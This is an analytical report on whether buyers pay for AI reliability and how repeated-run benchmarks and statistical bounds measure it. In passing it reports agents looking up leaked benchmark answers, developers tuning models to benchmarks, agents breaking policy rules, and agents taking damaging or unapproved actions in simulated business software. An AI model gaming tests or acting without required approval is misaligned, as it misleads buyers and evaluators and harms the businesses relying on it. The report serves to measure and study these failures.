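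Zhu uses ten "anchor" benchmarks, which have scores from both older and newer models, to place them on one scale. Contamination matters here because a model can score well on a benchmark without being more capable if the questions leaked into its training data. Zhu checked whether each anchor behaved differently for models released in different years, after allowing for their overall capability. Of the nine anchors that could be tested this way, six behaved differently. This is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because models from different years differ in other ways too.

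Zhu then dropped the six suspect anchors and estimated everything again. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The price gradient roughly halved under two of Zhu's three ways of handling error in the scores. When the scores were treated as free of error, it fell from 1.00 to 0.48 per standard deviation of capability.

That change greatly affects any estimate of an unexplained premium. Suppose a closed model costs six times as much as an open one and is one standard deviation more capable. With a gradient of 1.00, the extra capability explains a factor of e^1.00, or 2.7, so the closed model is still 2.2 times as expensive as its capability would predict. With a gradient of 0.48, capability explains a factor of only 1.6, and the closed model is 3.7 times as expensive as predicted. Zhu's other ways of handling error give figures between 2.6 and 3.9. The apparent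 premium therefore varies by more than two-thirds, although the prices are the same in every case and the ranking is almost the same.

The gradient doesn't affect a comparison between two models with equal scores. Contamination can still make the comparison misleading if it raises one group's scores more than the other's. Zhu's audit compares models by year of release, not open models with closed ones, so it can't show whether open models' scores are more inflated.

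Inflated scores are unlikely to explain the whole discount. In one of Demirer and colleagues' estimates, each point on the index goes with a price about 5% higher, and open models cost 86% less. Inflated scores could explain all of that only if open models were about 38 points weaker than they appear, on a scale where the best model scored just over 70. The required gap could be smaller, because errors in the scores tend to make the estimated price increase per point too low.

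All of these comparisons use posted prices, although large customers often negotiate undisclosed discounts. The comparisons also measure price per token rather than per task. If a closed model finishes a task in half as many tokens, a sixfold price gap per token is only a threefold gap per task. Zhu tried to estimate prices per completed task but had too little data to tell whether those prices had risen or fallen.

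### Other reasons to pay more

None of the three studies separately measures whether a model gives the same answer twice, indicates when an answer is uncertain, or fails only in minor ways. What benchmarks leave unexplained can be attributed to reliability only if other explanations are ruled out. Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations and say they cannot separate them.

**Speed.** Many companies sell access to the same open model, so price differences between them can't come from the model's own reliability. Demirer and colleagues nevertheless found large differences, with a standard deviation across sellers that in some cases reached 1.7 times the average price. Of the attributes they compared with price, only output speed had a statistically significant relation to it. The comparison doesn't fully control for reliability, because some sellers may run the model at lower numerical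 precision and some have more outages than others.

On Azure, more than half of business customers used a single model in any given month up to mid-2025. Most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their tokens to one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's leading models lost little. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a workshop report, describes the same pattern in later work by Fradkin and coauthors. Buyers upgrade within a brand more readily than they switch brands. This may be because the brand has been dependable, or because they have spent months adjusting their instructions to one developer's models and would have to start again with another's.

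**Data protection.** A company may refuse to send customer records to a model from China or to a small, unfamiliar hosting company. Nagle and Yue also met buyers who wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. The success of Chinese models in 2026 shows that such worries don't stop most traffic on OpenRouter, but they could still determine where a bank or a hospital sends its work.

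**Brand and liability.** Nagle and Yue quote the saying that "no one ever got fired for buying IBM". If a model fails, a manager can more easily defend having chosen a famous vendor, whether or not that vendor's models fail less often. A large vendor may also accept some legal responsibility. Under this report's definitions, a buyer who paid extra for these benefits would be paying for trust, and could do so without getting more reliable work. But brand can't easily explain the difference in posted prices, because Demirer and colleagues still find the 86% discount after accounting for differences between developers. That comparison depends on developers that sell both open and closed models.

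Benchmark scores can miss differences in capability. A developer can tune a model to popular benchmarks so that it scores as well as a rival but does worse on ordinary work. Buyers who notice will pay more for the rival, but they are paying for its higher average success rate, not for reliability.

Researchers could test for a reliability premium more directly. They could run each model many times on the same tasks, add the share of tasks on which every run succeeds to the price regression, and check whether the price gap between open and closed models shrinks. If models with steadier results cost more than others with the same average and kept their customers, reliability would be a much better explanation than it is now. Even then, reputation premiums of the kind Shapiro describes could keep prices above the value of the work.

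### Buyers who choose the cheaper model

Much of the demand is for models well below the best available. In December 2025, half of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored 44 or less on the 100-point index, and 90% went to models that scored about 60 or less. The best available model scored over 70. Programmers chose stronger models, with an average score of 51, than translation users, whose models averaged 32.

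This is good evidence that many buyers won't pay for capability they don't need, but weaker evidence about reliability. If a modest model translates product descriptions correctly nearly every time, a buyer who wants dependable translations has no reason to pay for a better one.

Prices by type of work are harder to reconcile with a reliability premium. In theory, buyers should pay most where undetected mistakes cost most. On OpenRouter, users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). They paid $0.16 for legal tasks, slightly less than the $0.17 for translation, even though a wrong notice date in a supplier contract can cost far more than a poor position in search results. This is evidence against a simple link between stakes and price on OpenRouter. But the platform's customers are mostly app developers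 and start-ups, and a law firm that buys a specialised product may not appear in these figures, so they are little guide to what law firms pay.

Buyers also respond to discounts. Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity that goes with a 1% change in price. They compared companies selling the same open model on the same day and adjusted for lasting differences between them. The elasticity was −1.11, so a seller that cuts its price by 10% can expect to process about 12% more tokens.

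Buyers do respond to price here, though only modestly given that the sellers offer nearly the same product. Part of the response comes from OpenRouter's own software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper sellers. The estimate also covers only open models, because closed models rarely vary in price between sellers, so it doesn't show how many of Anthropic's customers would leave for a cheaper rival. Demirer and colleagues expect a general fall in prices to have a smaller effect on total demand for AI, at least in the short run, since much of the measured response consists of customers moving between sellers. A weak response also wouldn't show that buyers value reliability, because customers who never compare prices respond weakly too.

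The clearest case of buyers trading down comes from Vercel's gateway. Claude Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as Claude Fable 5. Kitson reports that in August 2026, nine out of ten teams that had been using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Fable 5's share of all spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9%. The spending data don't show whether the two models were equally dependable for these teams' purposes, which would make the move a simple saving. If Fable 5 was more dependable, most of the teams didn't think the difference was worth double the price for all their work.

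In September the movement was in the other direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days of its arrival on the gateway it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Over its first 12 days it attracted twice as many teams as Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which had launched two days earlier at the same price. Some teams will pay double for a new model before they have had much chance to see how often it fails. They may be testing it, or relying on its benchmark scores and its maker's reputation.

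### A price band labelled "reliability premium"

In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst's note from the financial data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) sorts models by the price of a million output tokens. Rolfes calls the cheapest models, at $4.25 to $6, the "commodity floor" and attributes a "reliability premium" to the most expensive, which include Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 and Claude Mythos 5 at $50.

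The note's argument is sound as far as it goes: buyers should compare the cost of finished tasks, not of tokens. Let c be the price of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds and F the cost of a failure. If the buyer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the expected cost of a finished task is

[c + F × (1 − p)] / p.

Rolfes sets F, the cost of each failed attempt, at $17, for about ten minutes of an employee's time. An attempt by Opus 4.8 costs $0.60 and succeeds 90% of the time, so a finished task costs $2.56. An attempt by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 costs about $0.13 and succeeds 75% of the time, so a finished task costs $5.83, more than twice as much even though the model's tokens are cheaper.

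The success rates of 90% and 75%, the $17 and the number of tokens per attempt are all assumptions, and the token count is the same for every model. If Muse Spark also succeeded 90% of the time, its finished task would cost $2.03 and Opus would cost more. The two cost the same when Muse Spark succeeds 87.6% of the time, so Opus is cheaper only if the real difference is larger than 2.4 percentage points. Rolfes acknowledges this when comparing Opus with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which costs six cents more "only because we assume Anthropic is more reliable".

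PitchBook's label therefore describes a price band, not reliability. The calculation is still useful to a buyer who has measured success rates. Opus is worth its price if its success rate is 15 percentage points higher and a failure costs more than $2.24, or if its success rate is five points higher and a failure costs more than $7.93.

The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a model omits a contract clause and nobody notices, nobody retries the task, so for that kind of work the buyer needs to know the cost of undetected errors, which can be far more than $17. Rolfes also treats each attempt as independent but acknowledges that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. Retries then cost more than the formula gives, and the more reliable model's advantage grows.

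### What people say they would pay for

In a 2026 study of more than 80,000 AI users by Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, unreliability was the concern that participants cited most often. This doesn't show that they would pay for reliability. Someone can worry about wrong answers and still choose the cheapest model, then check its work or use it only where mistakes don't matter.

Garg's *Proof Before Premium* reports on 588 interviews about AI pricing that the software-review company G2 conducted with business professionals. Of the 558 who discussed paying extra for AI, 66% would accept only a modest premium, and only with proof of value. Another 14% would pay more for clearly superior AI, and 14% regarded any premium as a reason not to buy.

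When asked what justifies spending on AI, 64% of respondents cited efficiency and smoother workflows, 31% cited a measurable financial return, and only 5% mainly cited accuracy or quality. Taken literally, these answers suggest that few businesses pay for reliability for its own sake.

That reading is too strong because G2 put each answer in one category, and reliability affects all the categories. A digital transformation leader at a public-sector organisation told G2 that AI saved about half a day a week and that this was worth "a decent premium". If staff had to recheck everything the system produced, they would lose much of that time. Buyers may value reliability mainly because it saves them time, and describe it as efficiency.

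The results also call for caution because the sample includes people who sell AI as well as people who buy it. In a part of the study that separated the two groups, 151 respondents were buyers and 160 were vendors. G2 used AI to analyse the transcripts, and its researchers reviewed them afterwards. It doesn't give interview dates or a breakdown by country. The results suggest that buyers want evidence before they pay more, but they don't show how much a given improvement in accuracy is worth.

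In a choice experiment, researchers show each participant several versions of a product with different features and prices and ask which one they would buy. The participant might choose between a contract review for $12 that is wrong 5% of the time and one for $20 that is wrong 1% of the time. If participants choose each equally often, the typical participant would pay $8 to lower the chance of an error by 4 percentage points, which works out to $200 per avoided error. Adding a version in which a lawyer checks the result would show what people would pay for human review.

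The answers are hypothetical, and people often spend more freely in an experiment than they do from their own budget. Participants also know the error rate, which buyers in the market usually don't know.

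## Repeated-run tests: does the system get it right every time?

A buyer can estimate how often an AI system fails by giving it the same job several times and counting the failures. For AI agents, this kind of test goes back largely to τ-bench, released in 2024 by Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. τ-bench scores agents by pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

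### Returning a water bottle eight times

In each τ-bench task, an agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. The agent has a policy document and software tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. When the conversation ends, a program passes the agent only if the database matches the one correct final state and the agent mentioned both amounts.

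Yao and colleagues wanted each task to have exactly one correct outcome, because an ambiguous request could make a reliable agent look inconsistent. They ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times and checked the ones the agent rarely solved for ambiguities. The scoring still misses some mistakes. For example, an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

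OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it could do some tasks almost every time and others only now and then. Part of the variation came from the simulated customers, who worded their requests differently in each trial. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench does not deliberately alter the tasks or break the agent's tools, so it does not test how an agent copes with such problems.

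Later benchmarks have found similar gaps in much stronger models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% in all 20 runs (its pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success, at 58.3%, but second by pass^20, at 46.9%.

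These pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because they come from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. For GPT-5.2, this method gives 11.8%, but the model succeeded in all 20 trials on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%.

Fewer repetitions can still reveal a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. On *E-Bench* (2026), which requires exact changes to a product's data and gives no partial credit, Kimi-K3 scored 88% when one success in three attempts was enough and 59% when all three had to succeed. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that agents on another benchmark, APIFlow-Bench, scored within 7 percentage points of one another when one success in five attempts was enough, but were spread over 44 points when all five had to succeed.

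### Separating reliability from ability

A weak agent has a low pass^k even if it fails consistently, so Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that separate reliability from ability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web, handles files and reasons over several steps. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

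They ran every task five times. They also reworded each task's instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail with probability 0.2, and changed the format of the data it received. After the agent finished, they asked it how confident it was and used a language model to check for rules it had broken. This table gives the main measure for each dimension.

| Dimension | Main measure |
|---|---|
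| Consistency | average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| Robustness | accuracy after a change ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of violations |

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, c is the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

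Suppose an agent reviews the same supplier contract five times and gets it right four times. Its outcome consistency for that contract is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because the outcome is the same every time. With so few runs, the measure overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but it will average 0.2 over sets of five runs because some sets will, by chance, have many more successes than failures or the reverse.

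The preprint of the study had the opposite problem. A statistical error gave a score of 0 to every task that did not end the same way in all five runs, so a task with four successes scored no higher than one with three. Four readers reported the error, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it in the final version.

An agent can reach the same result by different routes in different runs, which matters to an auditor who has to follow what it did. *Trajectory consistency* compares the agent's actions from run to run, first by their mix and then by their order. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file and writes an answer in one run, and opens the file before searching in the next. The mix is identical, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so the score for order is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. *Resource consistency* compares the agent's use of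 resources such as time and tokens from run to run.

Robustness is a ratio, so weak and strong agents can be compared. An agent that completes 80% of tasks with the original instructions and 72% with reworded ones scores 72/80, or 0.90.

Predictability has three measures. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and success rate. The evaluators group tasks by the agent's stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1. *Discrimination* is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

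Suppose two agents each get nine of ten contracts right. One assigns 90% confidence to every contract, while the other assigns 99% to the nine it gets right and 10% to the one it gets wrong.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | 1 − Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every contract | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 99% for nine, 10% for one | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.999 |

The 0.50 counts a tie as half. The better calibrated agent is less useful here. Its confidence matches its average accuracy, but a lawyer looking for its mistake still has to read all ten contracts. With the other agent, the lawyer can go straight to the contract it was least confident about.

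For safety, the language model that looks for violations rates the severity of each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, scores 1 − 0.06 × 0.53, or 0.97. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. But the safety score is itself an average, so a score of 0.99 could mean low-severity violations in 4% of tasks or high-severity violations in 1%, which a buyer would be unlikely to consider equally safe.

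### Two years of new models

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

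The improvement looks small partly because of the scale. The tracker's 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The least accurate agent still scores 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency, because its accuracy can't fall much further and it fails in much the same way each time. That leaves the better agents limited room to score higher. The separate measures are more informative than the overall score.

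Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.85 if it got the same result in all five runs on about 77% of tasks and split four to one on the rest. That is a high score for this study, but a customer-service manager would notice if nearly a quarter of requests could either succeed or fail. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, while one that succeeds four times as often scores only 0.69, so outcome consistency is hard to interpret without accuracy.

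Most agents vary the order of their actions more than the mix. The cost of a task also varies, typically by roughly 20% to 40% around an agent's average, which corresponds to the tracker's resource consistency scores of 0.68 to 0.81. A vendor that charges a fixed price per task has to absorb that variation.

Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy by about 14% on average across the 15 agents, compared with 5% for changes to data formats and 3% for tool failures. Tool failures may have done less harm because an error message alerts the agent to try again, while an unfamiliar phrase gives no such warning. These failures may also have been easy to handle. Most agents scored near the maximum, and Rabanser and colleagues note that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Every agent's robustness score is slightly too low because the ratio is capped at 1. On a small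 benchmark, an unlucky run lowers the ratio, but a lucky one can't raise it past the cap.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination affects what dependable work is worth, because a buyer gains most from an agent whose failures can be found. The most accurate agent on the tracker has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence is little better than a coin toss at telling its successes from its failures. Even at the highest score, 0.75, a randomly chosen failure would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen success about a quarter of the time.

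Customers may see more variation than Rabanser and colleagues measured, because the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero wherever the developers allow it. The remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes look up GAIA's answers, for instance on websites that host copies of the benchmark, which would make the agents appear both accurate and consistent. They fixed the leaks they found before running the final tests.

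### Sixteen right answers

The newest models do much better on simple questions but still get some wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. The exam, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November, is named after Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Others ask the model to count objects, do simple sums or follow a formatting rule.

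The questions come in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The exam has two family measures:

- **Family pass@4** is the share of families that a model solves at least once.
- **Family pass^4** is the share of families in which it answers all four questions correctly in all four attempts, so that all 16 answers are right.

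Kelly and colleagues call the difference between them the Family Reliability Gap. They sampled each question six times and used those samples to estimate the result for four attempts. This measure is strict. If a model gets five of six answers right on one question and every other answer in the family right, the family scores only 5/15, or a third of a point, under Yao and colleagues' estimator.

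The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and all five reached 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across all 18.

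If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The observed 85.8% is much higher, so the leading models' errors must cluster on certain questions or families, much as GPT-4o's clustered on certain τ-bench tasks.

The family score doesn't show whether those errors recur on the same questions. Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong on single attempts. A model that always missed the same 12 questions, each in a different family, would have the same error rate and a family pass^4 of 91.2%, close to Astra's 92.4%. The ordinary pass^4 for single questions does separate recurring errors from random ones. It would be 97.8% for the model that always missed the same 12 questions, but about 91.5% for a model with the same error rate that was equally likely to miss any question.

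Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Perception errors can occur only on the 316 of 544 questions that include an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), so the models made at least twice as many mistakes per question with images as without. Giving them more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The results are therefore more worrying for a company that sends photographs of paper contracts than for one that sends clean text.

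### Easy questions, chosen because models missed them

Kelly and colleagues kept an easy seed question only if at least one of five earlier models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5) had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. Because of this selection, a test of 544 ordinary easy questions would almost certainly find fewer failures.

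Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws on traditional software engineering to separate tests that look for faults from tests that estimate reliability. To find faults, testers should seek out difficult cases. To estimate reliability, they need cases that represent what particular users will ask, even though these may uncover fewer new faults. Kelly and colleagues searched for faults, so the 7.6% of families that Astra failed is not an estimate of how often it would fail in an office.

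This objection has a good answer when the scores are used only to compare models. Questions that every model always gets right can't show which model is steadier, and the newest models on the leaderboard weren't used to choose the questions. They did better than their predecessors on most of them. But the selection could still favour some developers. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel and OpenAI had one, so the exam may contain more questions that exposed Google's and Anthropic's weaknesses. If new models inherit some of those weaknesses, part of OpenAI's lead could come from the choice of questions.

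People also did less well than the exam's name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered every seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8%. The leading models scored 96% to 98%, though the raters may not have answered the same mix of questions. The raters' figure comes from single attempts, so nobody knows how many people would get 16 out of 16. The models' errors are awkward for a buyer because they are hard to anticipate. An office manager has a fair idea of when a tired employee will miscount, but not of when a system that can prove theorems will make the same mistake.

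### Does capability bring reliability with it?

If a perfect model would also be reliable, a developer might reasonably ignore reliability and just make models better. Rabanser and colleagues find this argument convincing only when accuracy is nearly perfect, but the evidence supports it more than they do.

Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with overall reliability, 0.93 with predictability and 0.54 with consistency. More accurate agents were more reliable by these measures, even though reliability rose slowly.

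Some of the link between accuracy and predictability is built into the Brier score. An agent that always claims to be 90% confident scores 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.35 if it is right 20% of the time, even though it has no more insight into its own failures in the first case than in the second. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score depends on accuracy when an agent is overconfident. Discrimination comes closer to being independent, and it improved least.

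*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing how well a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, diagnose the causes of system failures, with three runs of each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. Nearly all of Sol's advantage came from solving cases in every run rather than only some.

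Other results point the other way. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to reach a solution. GPT-6 Astra's rise from fifth place to second on the 507 business tasks shows that two rankings can differ among strong models too. On Humanity's First Exam, Astra was nearly perfect on single attempts but failed about one in 13 families.

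Using a stronger model is probably the simplest way to get steadier work, but it may not be the cheapest, and it does little to help the buyer identify the remaining failures. General progress doesn't help a buyer choose between models with similar scores, as in the price comparisons on OpenRouter, because only repeated runs can show which one is steadier.

### Agents that are consistently wrong

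Developers can also object that users don't always want consistency. People who are brainstorming want varied answers, and an agent that always takes the same steps may get stuck when a website changes. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest that users leave out or reweight measures that don't suit their purpose. This is sensible advice for one buyer, but the overall score then depends on the weights chosen, so two vendors could each come first by using different weights.

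*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the problem. It recommends the same kinds of measure for financial agents but keeps them separate, and evaluators set a minimum for each before testing begins. A bank could then reject an agent that breaks too many rules, even if its results are consistent.

Consistency can also be worthless when the agent is consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents three times on each multi-stage analytical task and counted an attempt as a success only if every decision was correct. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero. One of these, GLM-5.3-Flash, failed all 18 tasks of this type on every attempt, so its outcome consistency on them by the formula (2p − 1)² is 1, the maximum. A vendor's claim of consistency therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how often the agent succeeds.

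### A different scaffold, a different day

Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. They say another scaffold could produce a quite different profile. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, for example, the model Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases in three runs with one scaffold. With another, it solved between 66% and 71%, so a vendor who ran each scaffold once could have found either one ahead.

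Laboratory scores are therefore a rough guide to a product that uses the same model inside different software. The buyer needs results for the whole product, and these can go out of date when the vendor changes the model or the instructions. *GardenBench* (2026) gives models the same questions at the same time of day on different days to catch such changes. Five runs in one afternoon would miss changes that a customer would notice when comparing Monday's contract review with Tuesday's.

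Having only 26 τ-bench tasks is another weakness. Each task makes up almost 4% of the set, so a few odd results can change an agent's score. Extra runs measure the agent's behavior on those 26 tasks more precisely, but they don't add new kinds of request. Evaluators with a fixed budget must split it between repeated runs and new tasks. New tasks are more useful to a company that receives many different requests, but a company whose agent processes the same form every day learns more from repeated runs.

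### Work without a single right answer

All these tests need a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. In τ-bench, a program compares two databases. Kelly and colleagues limit their exam to single-turn questions with short answers. But a market report or legal memorandum can take many acceptable forms, so two runs may produce very different reports that are both good, and comparing the texts would only measure how similar they are.

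An expert could grade each version instead, but that is expensive. Suppose a report costs $50 to generate and an expert takes four hours to grade it at $100 an hour. Generating and grading five reports on each of 100 topics would cost $225,000, including $200,000 for the experts. If two experts disagreed about a report, the evaluators would also have to work out whether the agent or the grading was inconsistent.

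Partial credit makes some longer work measurable. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) has agents experiment on the pins of an unknown circuit, then try to rebuild it, and scores how much of the circuit's function they reproduce. In the version without hints, GPT-6 Astra's two attempts at the same circuit differed by 15.4 percentage points on average, and it fully passed both times on only 27.8% of the tasks. A spread that large would matter to a client. But a small spread doesn't always mean good work. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had small gaps between their attempts because both attempts usually scored close to zero. Advice on whether to enter a market would also be harder to score than a circuit, because it is rarely clearly right or wrong.

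Repeated tests also start each attempt from the same point. τ-bench, for example, gives every trial a fresh copy of its database. In a company, an agent that records the wrong notice period in January may rely on that record in June and get the wrong date, even if every later step is correct. To see how often this happens, evaluators would need to let an agent work on the same files for months, and repeat the whole test several times.

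Repeated runs also reveal only some omissions. If five runs on the same 200 contracts list different renewal clauses, at least some of the lists are incomplete, but five identical lists could all be missing the same clauses.

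## Audits of benchmarks: why standard scores miss rare failures

A system that fails on average once in a hundred jobs has a 13% chance of passing all 200 tasks in a benchmark. A buyer can't tell from that perfect score whether the system fails once in a hundred jobs or once in a thousand. A larger benchmark would help, but only if its answer key is right, its scoring doesn't reward guesses and the system hasn't been exposed to the questions before. Audits of popular benchmarks have found problems with all three.

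### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability ε, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − ε)^n. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean record is good evidence that the failure rate is below ε. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the number of trials this takes, which for 95% confidence is

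n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − ε).

For small ε this is about 3/ε. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts how doctors use the same shortcut, the "rule of three", to bound the rate of complications that no patient has yet had.

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 jobs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 trials if one of them fails. In the earlier example, generating and grading one market report cost $450, so 3,000 reports would cost $1.35 million.

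Benchmarks are usually much smaller. On 200 tasks, a system that is 99% reliable will fail twice on average, and one that is 99.9% reliable will fail 0.2 times. In about one comparison in five, the better system won't get the higher score. A perfect score on 200 tasks is consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%, and a perfect single pass through the 26 tasks of Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* is consistent with a rate of 11%.

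Evaluators can easily overlook this uncertainty because the usual textbook formula for a confidence interval shows none when every trial passes. *LatentMD* (2026) gives the example of 180 passes in 180 trials, for which that formula puts the true rate at exactly 100%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for extreme results, gives a range from 97.9% to 100%. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), AI models turned plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models and met the required standard in all 604 cases, but the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

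### When failures come in clusters

The rule of three assumes independent trials. An evaluator could reach 3,000 trials by running 100 tasks 30 times each. But a system that gets a task right once will probably get it right again, so a repeat provides less evidence than a new task.

How much less depends on r, the correlation between runs of the same task. At r = 0, a repeat is as informative as a new task. At r = 1, every run of a task ends the same way and repeats add nothing. The beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe tasks with different failure rates, gives the values in between. When failures are rare, a clean run that follows j earlier clean runs of the same task is worth

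(1 − r) / (1 − r + j × r)

of a new trial. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found a correlation of 0.212 for damaging actions by AI agents, and cites 0.48 for scores on another agent benchmark, ClawsBench. With these values, 3,000 clean trials are worth much less than they seem.

| Correlation between runs of a task | Independent trials that 100 × 30 clean runs are worth | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
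|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.212 | 866 | 0.35% |
| 0.48 | 419 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

At a correlation of 0.48, a task's second clean run counts as about half a trial, and its thirtieth counts as less than a twentieth of one. Khurdi warns against comparing the two correlations directly because they describe different kinds of outcome. Neither correlation comes from a system that fails only once in a thousand jobs, so the true bound for such a system could be anywhere in the table.

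Different tasks can fail together too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 tasks built from 47 templates, with only names, details and wording changed within each template, so its statistics treat the template as the unit. If all tasks from one template succeeded or failed together, 201 tasks without a failure would provide only as much evidence as 47 independent tasks, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1.5% to about 6%.

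These figures support running new tasks rather than repeating old ones, but Khurdi's own experiment shows that an evaluator who runs each task only once can miss damage. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each of 2,128 runs. No model did damage on every run of any task. In the development runs, 13 pairings of a model with a task produced damage at least once, and a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time. (A second set of models gave 57.5%, but from only five pairings, too few by the standard Khurdi had set in advance.) Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs of one task. An evaluator would need 18 runs of that task for a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

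### Mistakes in the answer key

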